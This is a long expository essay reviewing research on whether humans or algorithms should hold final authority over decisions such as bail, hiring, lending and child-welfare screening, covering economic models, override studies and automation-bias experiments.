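The idea that someone can hold a power without really using it comes from work on companies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss can always overrule her subordinate. But if she knows little about the options and his interests are close enough to hers, she does best to accept his proposal, because she might pick something worse herself. An overloaded boss has less time to learn about each option, so she accepts more proposals, including some she would have rejected had she known more.

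The officials in the Dutch grants department who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposals had formal authority, but the computer had most of the real authority. Aghion and Tirole's argument suggests that nominal review need not come from laziness. A reviewer with two minutes for each file may be right that overruling the software on a hunch would lead to worse decisions. Telling her to be more independent wouldn't help unless she also had time to learn more about the case.

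Aghion and Tirole also explain why a boss might choose to give up formal authority. A subordinate who expects her to overrule him has less reason to investigate. If she lets him decide, he works harder, but he will sometimes choose what suits him rather than her.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, put an AI system into this model. An organisation employs a person, such as a caseworker, and also has an AI. Each case has one option that is best for the organisation, another that the caseworker prefers, and others so bad that choosing blindly would be a mistake. Events happen in this order:

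1. The organisation gives the final say to either the caseworker or the AI.
2. The caseworker decides how hard to investigate the case.
3. Whichever of the two lacks the final say reports what it has found.
4. The one with the final say chooses an option, or takes no action if neither has found anything.

The AI follows the organisation's goals, but it identifies the best option only some of the time. The caseworker's preferences differ somewhat from the organisation's, and investigating takes effort. If the AI has the final say, decisions fit the organisation's goals better, but the caseworker puts in less effort because much of her work would make no difference.

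Suppose the best option is worth 100 to the organisation and the caseworker's favourite is worth 80. The AI identifies the best option in 60% of cases. The caseworker gets a private benefit of 0.8 from her favourite and 0.4 from the best option, and the effort needed to succeed in a share *e* of her investigations reduces her benefit by *e*²/2. If she has the final say, she chooses a success rate of 56%. If the AI has the final say, her findings matter only in the 40% of cases where it has found nothing, and she cuts her success rate to 32%. The organisation earns an average of 71.2 per case when she decides and 70.2 when the AI does, so it should let her decide.

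If the caseworker had worked equally hard in both arrangements, the organisation would have earned 77.9 by giving the AI the final say. In this model, then, the only reason to give her authority is that it motivates her to work harder. Once the AI's success rate reaches her degree of alignment, here 80%, the organisation does better to let the AI decide, no matter how much authority increases her effort.

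Athey and colleagues draw some odd conclusions from this trade-off. An organisation might deliberately use a less reliable AI so that staff keep making an effort. It might even bias the AI towards options staff dislike, so that they investigate to avoid its recommendations. The second idea would be hard to defend in a benefits office, because the biased recommendation would still determine the claim whenever the caseworker's investigation found nothing.

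The model leaves out the most obvious reason to automate, saving the caseworker's salary, because she stays employed in both arrangements. The paper includes no data, so experiments would have to test whether people slack off when software has the final say.

A further assumption is that everyone knows how reliable the AI is. In practice an organisation may know only its average reliability. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains the problem with a bridge whose spans alternate between two metres, which is safe, and eight metres, which sags. The average span is five metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If she can tolerate only six metres, the five-metre average makes the bridge look safe when it isn't.

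In Gans's model, the supports are questions that the AI can answer reliably, and the gaps are where it has to guess. Users meet the gaps more often than a simple average of gap lengths implies. A user who can see where the gaps are can rely on the AI elsewhere, even if it would be too risky to use everywhere. This is a reason to automate some cases and refer others to staff, as some lenders do with borderline scores. But a score far from the threshold can be unreliable if the applicant is unlike anyone in the data, and a rule that refers only borderline scores would not send that applicant to staff.

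### When the algorithm does better without the person

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how a person who combines an algorithm's advice with her own knowledge can go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. For example, a loan officer might notice two missed payments in a file and also see a low score from the algorithm. The score is low partly because of those payments, so she counts them twice if she treats it as separate evidence.

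This mistake can be large. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of real cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease. Two positive results mean an 83.1% chance, but only if the doctor and the AI used different evidence. If both relied entirely on the same X-ray and read it the same way, the second result would add nothing, and a doctor who ignored the overlap would be far too confident.

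The main model is about estimating a number, such as a patient's risk. It measures the quality of information by its precision, the inverse of the variance of its errors. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the algorithm's evidence that the person already has. The precision of the algorithm's information is *a*, and *T* is the total precision of that information, the person's own information and the prior information common to both. A person who ignores the overlap has an average squared error of 1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*², where the second term is the penalty for overlap.

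Suppose the person's own information and the background knowledge each have a precision of 1, the algorithm's has a precision of 1.5, and the overlap is one half. The formulas in the paper then give these results:

| Who decides | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.500 |
| The person with the algorithm's advice, ignoring the overlap | 0.408 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.400 |
| The person with the algorithm's advice, allowing for the overlap | 0.385 |

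Advice helps the person here, but she still does worse than the algorithm working alone. How precise the algorithm must be to do better alone than the person does with its advice depends on the overlap. With the same background knowledge, its precision must be about 2.6 times the person's when the overlap is a quarter and 1.4 times when it is a half. When the overlap is three-quarters or more, any advantage over the person is enough. Weak advice can also be worse for her than no advice, but only if the overlap is more than a half.

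All of this follows from the assumption that people neglect overlap. A person who combined the two sources correctly would never do worse than the algorithm alone, however good it became, so accuracy would be no reason to remove her. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if algorithms improve and people don't learn to use them better. They recommend training staff to recognise overlap and designing algorithms to predict what staff are likely to miss.

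Amin and colleagues' conclusion that automation is inevitable depends on how much information the algorithm can reach, because in their model that information limits its precision. If the decisive facts never enter the file, as when an assessment form has no place to record an amputation, the algorithm may never reach the threshold. Earlier experiments, including one with radiologists, give some support to the assumption of neglect, but Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real workplaces to future research. Without that measurement, a manager can't use the threshold to decide whether to remove a reviewer.

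### Workers who delegate too much

The reviewer in Amin and colleagues' model makes an honest mistake, but the worker in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) leaves too much to the AI without making one. She can do a case herself or pass it to the AI, with or without checking the answer. If she spots an error, she redoes the work. Checking takes effort, and some people are better at it than others.

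The problem arises because errors matter more to the institution than to the worker. In the paper's main illustration, a correct result is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, and an error costs them 6 and 12 respectively. The institution also bears 30% of the cost of her effort. She gets 75% of cases right, and the AI gets 65%. If she can't spot the AI's errors and doing a case herself costs her 1.25 in effort, she earns 3.25 from doing it and 3.1 from passing it to the AI, so she does it herself.

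If an upgrade raises the AI's accuracy from 65% to 67%, passing a case on becomes worth 3.38 to her, and she stops doing the work altogether. Although nobody has misunderstood anything, the share of correct results drops from 75% to 67%, and the value to the institution drops from about 7.1 to 5.4 per case.

She switches all at once because, in the basic model, her payoff changes in direct proportion to the share of cases she delegates, so she delegates either everything or nothing. Huang and colleagues show in an extension that the switch is gradual if heavy delegation becomes steadily more burdensome to her. She still delegates too much, and the excess depends on the gap between her interests and the institution's and on how weak she is at checking. Workers who are good at checking can become more valuable when they get the AI.

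The paper does not test these predictions. It uses one clinician's records from a radiology dataset to infer the abilities the model would attribute to that person, which it describes as fitting the model to data rather than validating it. If the model is right, naming a human reviewer does little unless the reviewer has a reason to check. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding visible checking leads more workers to do it. But an institution will pay for such rewards only if it bears the cost of the errors itself.

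### When somebody else bears the cost

A benefits agency may bear only a small part of that cost. Suppose every error is a wrongful refusal. Software deciding alone makes an error in 6% of cases, and a human reviewer reduces this to 5%. Review costs $40 per case. Each error costs the agency $200 in complaints and correspondence, and costs the claimant $5,000 in lost income and its consequences.

| | Agency's costs only | Agency's and claimant's costs |
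|---|---|---|
| Cost of one error | $200 | $5,200 |
| Saving from review, per case | $2 | $52 |
| Cost of review, per case | $40 | $40 |
| Cheaper choice | Automate | Review |

Human review prevents one error in every 100 cases. This saves the agency an average of $2 per case, but review costs $40, so the agency automates. If claimants' losses are included, review saves $52 per case, which is more than it costs. Automating therefore saves the agency money but leaves society worse off.

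Liability could change the agency's choice. The agency breaks even on review when an error costs it $4,000 in total, because 1% of $4,000 is $40. It already bears $200 of that, so it would need to expect another $3,800 in liability per error. But many victims never file a claim, and some who do will lose. If one victim in four succeeds, each successful claim would have to cost the agency $15,200.

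That is about three times what the claimant lost. If a court awarded each successful claimant $5,000, the agency's expected liability would be $1,250 per error. Review would then save the agency $14.50 per case, which is less than review costs, so the agency would still automate. With awards of $5,000, at least 76% of victims would have to succeed before the savings from review covered its cost. Making claims easier can therefore have the same effect as making awards larger. A regulator's fine could also make up the difference, although the claimant would get nothing from it.

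The example depends heavily on the one-point difference in error rates. When everyone's costs are counted, review is worth the money only if it prevents at least 0.77 errors per 100 cases. If the reviewer prevented only half an error per 100 cases, automating would be right, and liability high enough to stop it would waste money. If she merely signed what the software produced, society would pay for her time without any reduction in errors. Past records and experiments provide better evidence on such differences than any model can.

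Liability also doesn't guarantee that an agency will keep a human reviewer. An agency that could cut the software's error rate to 5% for $10 per case would do that instead of paying $40 for a reviewer. Claimants would face the same risk of a wrongful refusal, so by this measure they would be no worse off. A claimant who thinks she is owed a hearing by a person would disagree, because the calculation doesn't include the value of a hearing.

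### Many organisations, one algorithm

The models so far consider one organisation at a time, but correlated errors become a problem when many organisations use the same software. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three refuse one good applicant in 1,000. If they use the same algorithm, data and threshold, all three refuse one in ten. Each lender's error rate is still 10%, so no lender would notice the problem from its own figures.

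Economists and computer scientists call shared reliance on one algorithm monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. The usual worry is that a shock will make every lender's model fail at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) identifies a problem that can arise without a shock. In its model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

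A small case shows how this can backfire. Let three candidates be worth 200, 100 and 0 to any firm. Evaluators make mistakes according to the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which rankings further from the true order are less likely. An evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Each firm can then expect a hire worth the following amount:

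| This firm uses | The other firm uses an evaluator | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| The algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. They end up with 123.6 each, slightly less than the 124.1 they would have had if each had used its own evaluator. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the next name on the same list, whose mistakes have already affected the first choice. A separate evaluator would have given it a fresh opinion.

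The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces the trap. Their proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must still be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, a firm choosing second must do better when its rival ranks less accurately. Kleinberg and Raghavan do not show that real algorithms fall in the range of accuracy where the trap occurs.

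Later models suggest that the danger to overall hiring quality is smaller. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms take their rivals' behaviour into account instead of all interviewing the same top candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one type of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

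In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), one of whom helped find the hiring trap, dispute the fear that a single algorithm will shut some people out everywhere. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. A candidate whom one firm ranks second may get the next firm's job, because the top candidate has already been hired. They accept that a shared algorithm would exclude more people if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, but point out that this amounts to assuming that more jobs exist when firms use different algorithms.

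That is a good reply for hiring, but it works much less well for loans and benefits, where approving one person doesn't normally take a place from another. A lender can approve everyone above its threshold, and an agency should pay everyone who qualifies. The fixed score that Hedden and Raghavan set aside is usual in those settings, and shared errors can increase the number of people whom every provider turns away.

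Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm loses information that several different ones would provide. Combining several algorithms into one shared system could recover that information, though they doubt this is practical. They also see an advantage in monoculture, because discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many.

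Exclusion is the part of the theory with the most direct evidence. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games designed by one vendor, pymetrics, whose models compared their play with that of each employer's existing staff. The researchers classified scores below 0.5, which 41.8% of applications received, as "do not recommend". They treated these as rejections because employers with thousands of applicants were unlikely to look at those people again. The employers still made the final decisions, and some used finer categories than yes or no.

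Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than the researchers would have expected if each position's results had been independent. They made the same comparison with an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. There, the number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to the number expected if the companies' responses were independent. The two datasets cover different jobs, countries and selection stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a vendor.

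Applying more widely helps, but it takes many applications. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only for jobs connected to those they had already sought, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Part of the reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so poor results from one session could count against an applicant for most of a year.

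These records show correlated rejections, which are not necessarily correlated errors. Some applicants may have been unsuitable for every job they applied for, and Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict how well people work. Testing Kleinberg and Raghavan's result would require knowing how well the people hired performed and how well those rejected would have performed if hired.

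## Past records: did the algorithm or the person decide better?

The benefits agency in the earlier example should have kept its reviewer because she prevented one error in every 100 cases. That figure was hypothetical. Records of real decisions can show whether people who depart from an algorithm prevent errors or add them, and researchers have compared experts with formulas since the 1920s. But a record shows only what happened after the actual decision. If a judge jails a man before trial, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court if released.

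### A century of comparisons

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would reoffend after release. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), Burgess listed 21 facts, such as whether a man had held a job, gave a point for each favourable one and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

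Burgess also compared his score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. When the score predicted that a man would keep to his parole, it was right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The score therefore beat the better psychiatrist by one percentage point on the first prediction and matched the better one on the second, although the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" and the score had to classify everyone.

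The American psychologist Paul Meehl gathered this study and about a dozen others in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He concluded that formulas were seldom worse than experts and often much better. He limited this claim to questions with a few possible answers and to cases where the expert and the formula had the same information. He thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions and might also be needed to collect facts, such as a patient's expression.

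Later reviews support him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially more accurate in 33–47% of studies, depending on the analysis. By Recht's count, the review covered 136 comparisons, and people did substantially better in fewer than 6% of them. In nearly half, neither was clearly more accurate, so the case for using a formula there would have to rest on cost or consistency.

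### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from how researchers score the predictions. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 30 of them will reoffend. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the prisoner reoffends and 0 if not. A forecaster who gives every prisoner the same probability *p* of reoffending gets a penalty of 0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*². This is lowest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.3, their actual reoffending rate. A psychiatrist who puts everyone at 50% gets 0.25.

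She can do better than 0.21 only by giving higher probabilities to the right prisoners. Their files are identical, so she would need to know something that isn't in them. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula that week. Meehl accepted that experts might notice such things, but he wanted researchers to count how often experts were right when they thought they had noticed one, which is what studies of overrides do.

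The argument doesn't show that any particular algorithm is good. A real formula uses past rates, and Recht points out that populations change faster than people update their formulas. Some medical risk assessments stay in use for decades although they become ineffective within years. The argument also depends on judging decisions by their average result, which makes sense for an agency with thousands of cases but not for a prisoner who cares about his own case.

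### The outcomes nobody sees

Meehl's method requires the outcome of each case, but many outcomes are unknown. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome, or label.

| Decision | What the record shows | What nobody observes |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | Whether released defendants missed court or were rearrested | What jailed defendants would have done |
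| Credit | Whether borrowers repaid | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Hiring | How long the people hired stayed | How rejected applicants would have done |
| Child welfare | What investigators found in the families they visited | What they would have found in the others |

Banks fill this gap with reject inference, but a guess about the missing people can determine whether the algorithm or the person looks better. Suppose 100 defendants have the same low score. A judge jails 20 who worry her and releases 80, of whom eight miss court. An analyst might ignore the judge's skill at spotting risk, assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like the released ones, and conclude that an algorithm could release all 100 with a 10% failure rate. If the judge was right to worry and half of the 20 would have missed court, the true rate is 18%.

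Differences between judges make it possible to test an algorithm without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a court assigns cases more or less at random, so that a lenient judge and a strict judge see the same mix of people. The lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, and 16 miss court, so her ten extra detentions prevented two failures. An algorithm then chooses ten people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record. If six of those ten missed court, the algorithm would have prevented three times as many failures as the strict judge by jailing the same number of extra people. This method can only test the algorithm on people whom the lenient judge released.

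### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required the city's judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so "crime" in the study's main results means failing to appear. The researchers trained an algorithm on the records of some released defendants and tested it on others. The algorithm combined many decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no questions about a case.

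The researchers then simulated a court that released defendants in order of the algorithm's predicted risk, starting with the lowest, until it had released as many people as the judges did. Crime fell by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the court could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time. Much of the possible improvement came from defendants with very high risk scores. The judges had released nearly half of those whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%.

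Both headline figures involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to use the behaviour of similar defendants who went free to estimate what those people would have done. The comparison between lenient and strict judges supports the finding that judges often jailed the wrong people, but it can't confirm the exact percentages. The simulation also assumes that the court obeys the algorithm and that defendants behave as they did before. Judges might care about outcomes that the algorithm doesn't predict. Kleinberg and colleagues checked the most obvious ones, violent crime and racial equity, and still found gains.

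Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a more cautious estimate from another analysis of New York judges. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, though the share could be much higher.

### When managers overrule a hiring test

The judges Kleinberg and colleagues studied had never worked with the algorithm. Overrides are a more direct test, because a person has seen the algorithm's output and decided against it. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for a routine service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The median worker stayed only 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training, so the researchers treated a longer stay as a sign of a better hire.

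The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could ignore the rating. Because locations adopted the test at different times, the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Managers made an exception when they hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. At a location with an average rate of exceptions, the test increased the time hires stayed in the job by about 26%. Where exceptions were one standard deviation more common than average, the increase was about 9%.

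Among 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, the people they hired stayed about 6% less time than those hired by colleagues at the same location from similar applicants. Data on output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, showed no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers.

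Hoffman and colleagues could also see how long some of the applicants whom managers had passed over stayed in the job, because the firms hired them in a later month. The managers' biggest exceptions, in which they chose a red applicant over a green one, had the worst results. The greens they passed over stayed about 14% longer than the reds. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, but that estimate is too imprecise to show whether there was a real difference.

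The data doesn't include job offers. If every green applicant turns a manager down and she hires a yellow one, she appears to have overruled the test. The researchers repeated the analysis using only groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely, and got similar results. But they had no experiment in which some managers lost their discretion. The study is stronger evidence for limiting exceptions than for removing managers, who also interviewed the applicants and may have improved hiring decisions when they followed the test.

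### When judges overrule a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a similar pattern among bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges there received an algorithm's recommendation in 37,855 cases and overrode it in 18% of them. They jailed 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, probably out of caution in most cases, and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

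To work out how the algorithm would have done alone, the researchers needed the misconduct rate for everyone it would have released, including people the judges jailed. They estimated this from differences between judges. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 12% of those released, while judges who release 90% see it from 14%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everybody gives 16%, which is the estimate for the whole group. In the real data, judges released 88% of the defendants recommended for release, so the line did not have to be extended far. Without this estimate, anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could have been worse than the algorithm, depending on what the jailed defendants would have done.

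Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that judges who preferred to release more people would not look less accurate. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

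The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they used facts outside the score differently. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

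These judges had little chance to learn more than the algorithm. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually took under five minutes. A judge who had questioned the defendant might have found more relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. Even so, the city would have gained on average by automating the decisions, and would have gained more by letting only the best judges override the algorithm. Those judges would be hard to identify without this kind of analysis, because they were similar to the other judges in age, politics and experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

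### When the score itself is wrong

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better when their software broke down. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records such as past welfare contact and criminal history. If the predicted risk that a child would end up in care was high enough, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

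A technical fault then fed the tool wrong data, often zeros where a family had a history, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and examined 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff often acted as though they had seen the correct score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated, but only about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of those they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. Staff had more trouble catching errors that overstated risk. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

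This evidence favors the person instead, because software acting alone would have followed every wrong score. Staff could hear the caller and look up the family's records in a separate system, where the history was still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is unclear whether people hired later, who had never worked without a score, would have noticed as much.

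The study doesn't show that staff predict better than a working algorithm, because it judges them largely by whether they agreed with the score the algorithm should have produced. Many of the errors in the scores were also small. The study does show that letting staff override the algorithm can protect against faulty data. Suppose software alone makes two fewer errors per 100 cases than staff with overrides on a normal day, but 20 more on a day when its data is faulty. Automation then makes fewer errors overall only if the data is faulty on fewer than one day in 11. An agency could also guard against faults by checking its data feeds. Staff in Allegheny County corrected for the fault case by case, but their corrections did not immediately reveal it.

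The bail and child-welfare findings are consistent if the value of an override depends on what the person knows. The hotline staff had facts that the software had lost. Most of the bail judges had the same report as the algorithm and a few additional details, which they used badly.

### Simulated automation and the real thing

A person made the final decision in all of these studies, so every figure for an algorithm acting alone is calculated rather than observed. The bail calculations are careful, but removing judges from a court would change other things besides who decides, so the actual results could differ.

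People decide differently when an algorithm advises them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges got recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation changes the personal consequences of a decision for the judge, who may find leniency easier to defend when the algorithm advised it. A judge's decisions with a recommendation are therefore a poor guide to what she would decide without one, and software faces no such consequences.

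Automation would also remove some of the evidence needed to check it. Because some judges were more lenient than others, researchers could estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. If software jailed everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, no similar people would go free, and nobody could discover that the threshold was too low. The court would have to release a few high-scoring defendants at random to find out.

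Consumer lending has long records of software deciding alone, but they don't show whether it decides better than a loan officer either. Upstart arranges about nine in ten of its loans without its own staff stepping in, and it can see how those loans perform. To make the comparison, it would also need a loan officer's decisions on the same applicants, and some outcomes for people the software would have refused and for people the officer would have refused. The evidence that removing people improves decisions is therefore strongest for bail, where it still comes from a simulation.

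### Whether to predict at all

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan reject the premise of this comparison, that decisions about people should be based on predictions of what they will do. In a passage that Recht quotes, they argue that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem neither improves anyone's understanding of it nor helps to find better interventions. For example, a defendant may miss court because she has no childcare, and a score that correctly marks her as a risk does not show the judge that childcare would help. The results from the mid-Atlantic city give this argument some support. The most accurate judges there were much more likely to order treatment or counselling, while the algorithm could recommend only release, check-ins or jail.

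A score can also predict an outcome accurately without improving decisions, because the outcome may be a poor measure of what the organisation wants. Courts want to prevent crime but record arrests, and the firms in the hiring study wanted good workers but measured how long they stayed. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, argue that organisations should examine such gaps before deciding whether to build a tool.

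*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which a widely used commercial score called COMPAS was right about reoffending 65% of the time. Online participants with little or no expertise were right 62% of the time on average. More advanced methods don't necessarily help. Angelova and colleagues found that a simple points system in the city they studied predicted misconduct about as well as the kind of algorithm used in the New York study. That suggests accuracy is limited more by the facts on file than by the technique. Language models may improve predictions because they can read more of a file than earlier software could, but they still won't have facts that were never recorded.

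Hiring tools may have an even weaker basis. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) writes that no vendor, as far as he knows, has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. He describes a video interview tool that gave the same candidate a much higher score when investigators digitally added a bookshelf to the background. The test that Hoffman and colleagues studied did predict how long people stayed in the job, so some products work to a degree. But the vendor chose to share that data and remained anonymous, so the study was not equivalent to an independent audit.

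People must pass the same test. A judge who jails a defendant because she expects him to flee is also making a prediction, based on arrests and a file with little in it. If it is wrong to lock someone up for something he hasn't done yet, it is wrong whether software or a person makes the prediction. Narayanan concedes that ordinary job interviews are not very effective. Much of the objection is therefore to basing decisions on predictions at all, and it doesn't settle whether software or a person should make the prediction when an institution insists on one.

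In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reject the argument that algorithms need no special scrutiny because people's minds are black boxes too. Organisations make most important decisions through procedures, and they require officials to give reasons and hear challenges because individuals are biased and hard to read. They argue that software should have to meet the same standard, but that it often removes those protections. This is a fair demand, but some human procedures don't meet it either. In the bail hearings that Angelova and colleagues studied, the defendant appeared by video from jail, and the judge typically asked no questions and had already decided.

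## Experiments on people who check a machine's decision

Experiments can measure a reviewer's contribution more directly than court records can. Researchers randomly assign people to decide with or without an algorithm's advice, using cases whose answers are already known. The algorithm's answers to the same cases show what would have happened if nobody had checked. In most of these experiments, people decide better with advice than without it, but worse than the algorithm does alone. The exceptions tend to involve people who were better than the algorithm at the task or had information it lacked.

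### Automation bias and sensible reliance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. A person can rely heavily on an algorithm without showing this bias. Suppose an algorithm is right in 90 of 100 benefit claims, an officer working alone is right in 80, and she can't tell which ten the algorithm got wrong. She does best by accepting all 100 answers, including the ten errors. She shows automation bias if the algorithm refuses a claim because a payslip is missing and she signs the refusal even though the payslip is in the file in front of her.

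Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, distinguish two errors that earlier research had found to be common. People make omission errors when they fail to notice that the system has gone wrong, and commission errors when they follow the system without considering evidence against it.

Some experiments measure automation bias in a way that can't distinguish it from sensible reliance on the machine. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, measures it by how often participants agreed with the AI. An officer who sensibly accepted all 100 of the AI's answers would therefore get the highest possible score for bias.

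A more informative measure is the share of cases in which people made errors they would probably have avoided without the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a share of about 7% in an experiment with pathologists. These errors were not more frequent under time pressure, though there may have been too few to tell, but they did seem more severe. The pathologists also resisted suggestions that contradicted their first opinion, whether or not the suggestions were correct. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a much larger effect in a 2023 experiment on mammograms, in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Because that drop was measured only in cases where the advice was wrong, it shows how badly reviewers can fail when they are most needed but gives little indication of how often that happens.

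### Members of the public with a risk score

Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real American defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew whether each had missed court or been rearrested. Some participants also saw the prediction of an algorithm about as accurate as those used in US courts. Participants earned more money for more accurate estimates.

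The researchers scored each estimate as one minus the Brier penalty, so a perfect estimate scored 1. Participants without the algorithm averaged 0.756, participants with it averaged 0.786, and the algorithm alone scored 0.807. Its advice therefore closed about three-fifths of the gap between unaided participants and the algorithm. False alarms, in which a participant gave a high-risk rating to a defendant who then caused no trouble, fell from 17.7% without the advice to 14.8% with it. The algorithm alone would have produced 10.1%. Over their 25 cases, 64% of the participants who saw the algorithm's predictions did worse than it did, and 24% did better.

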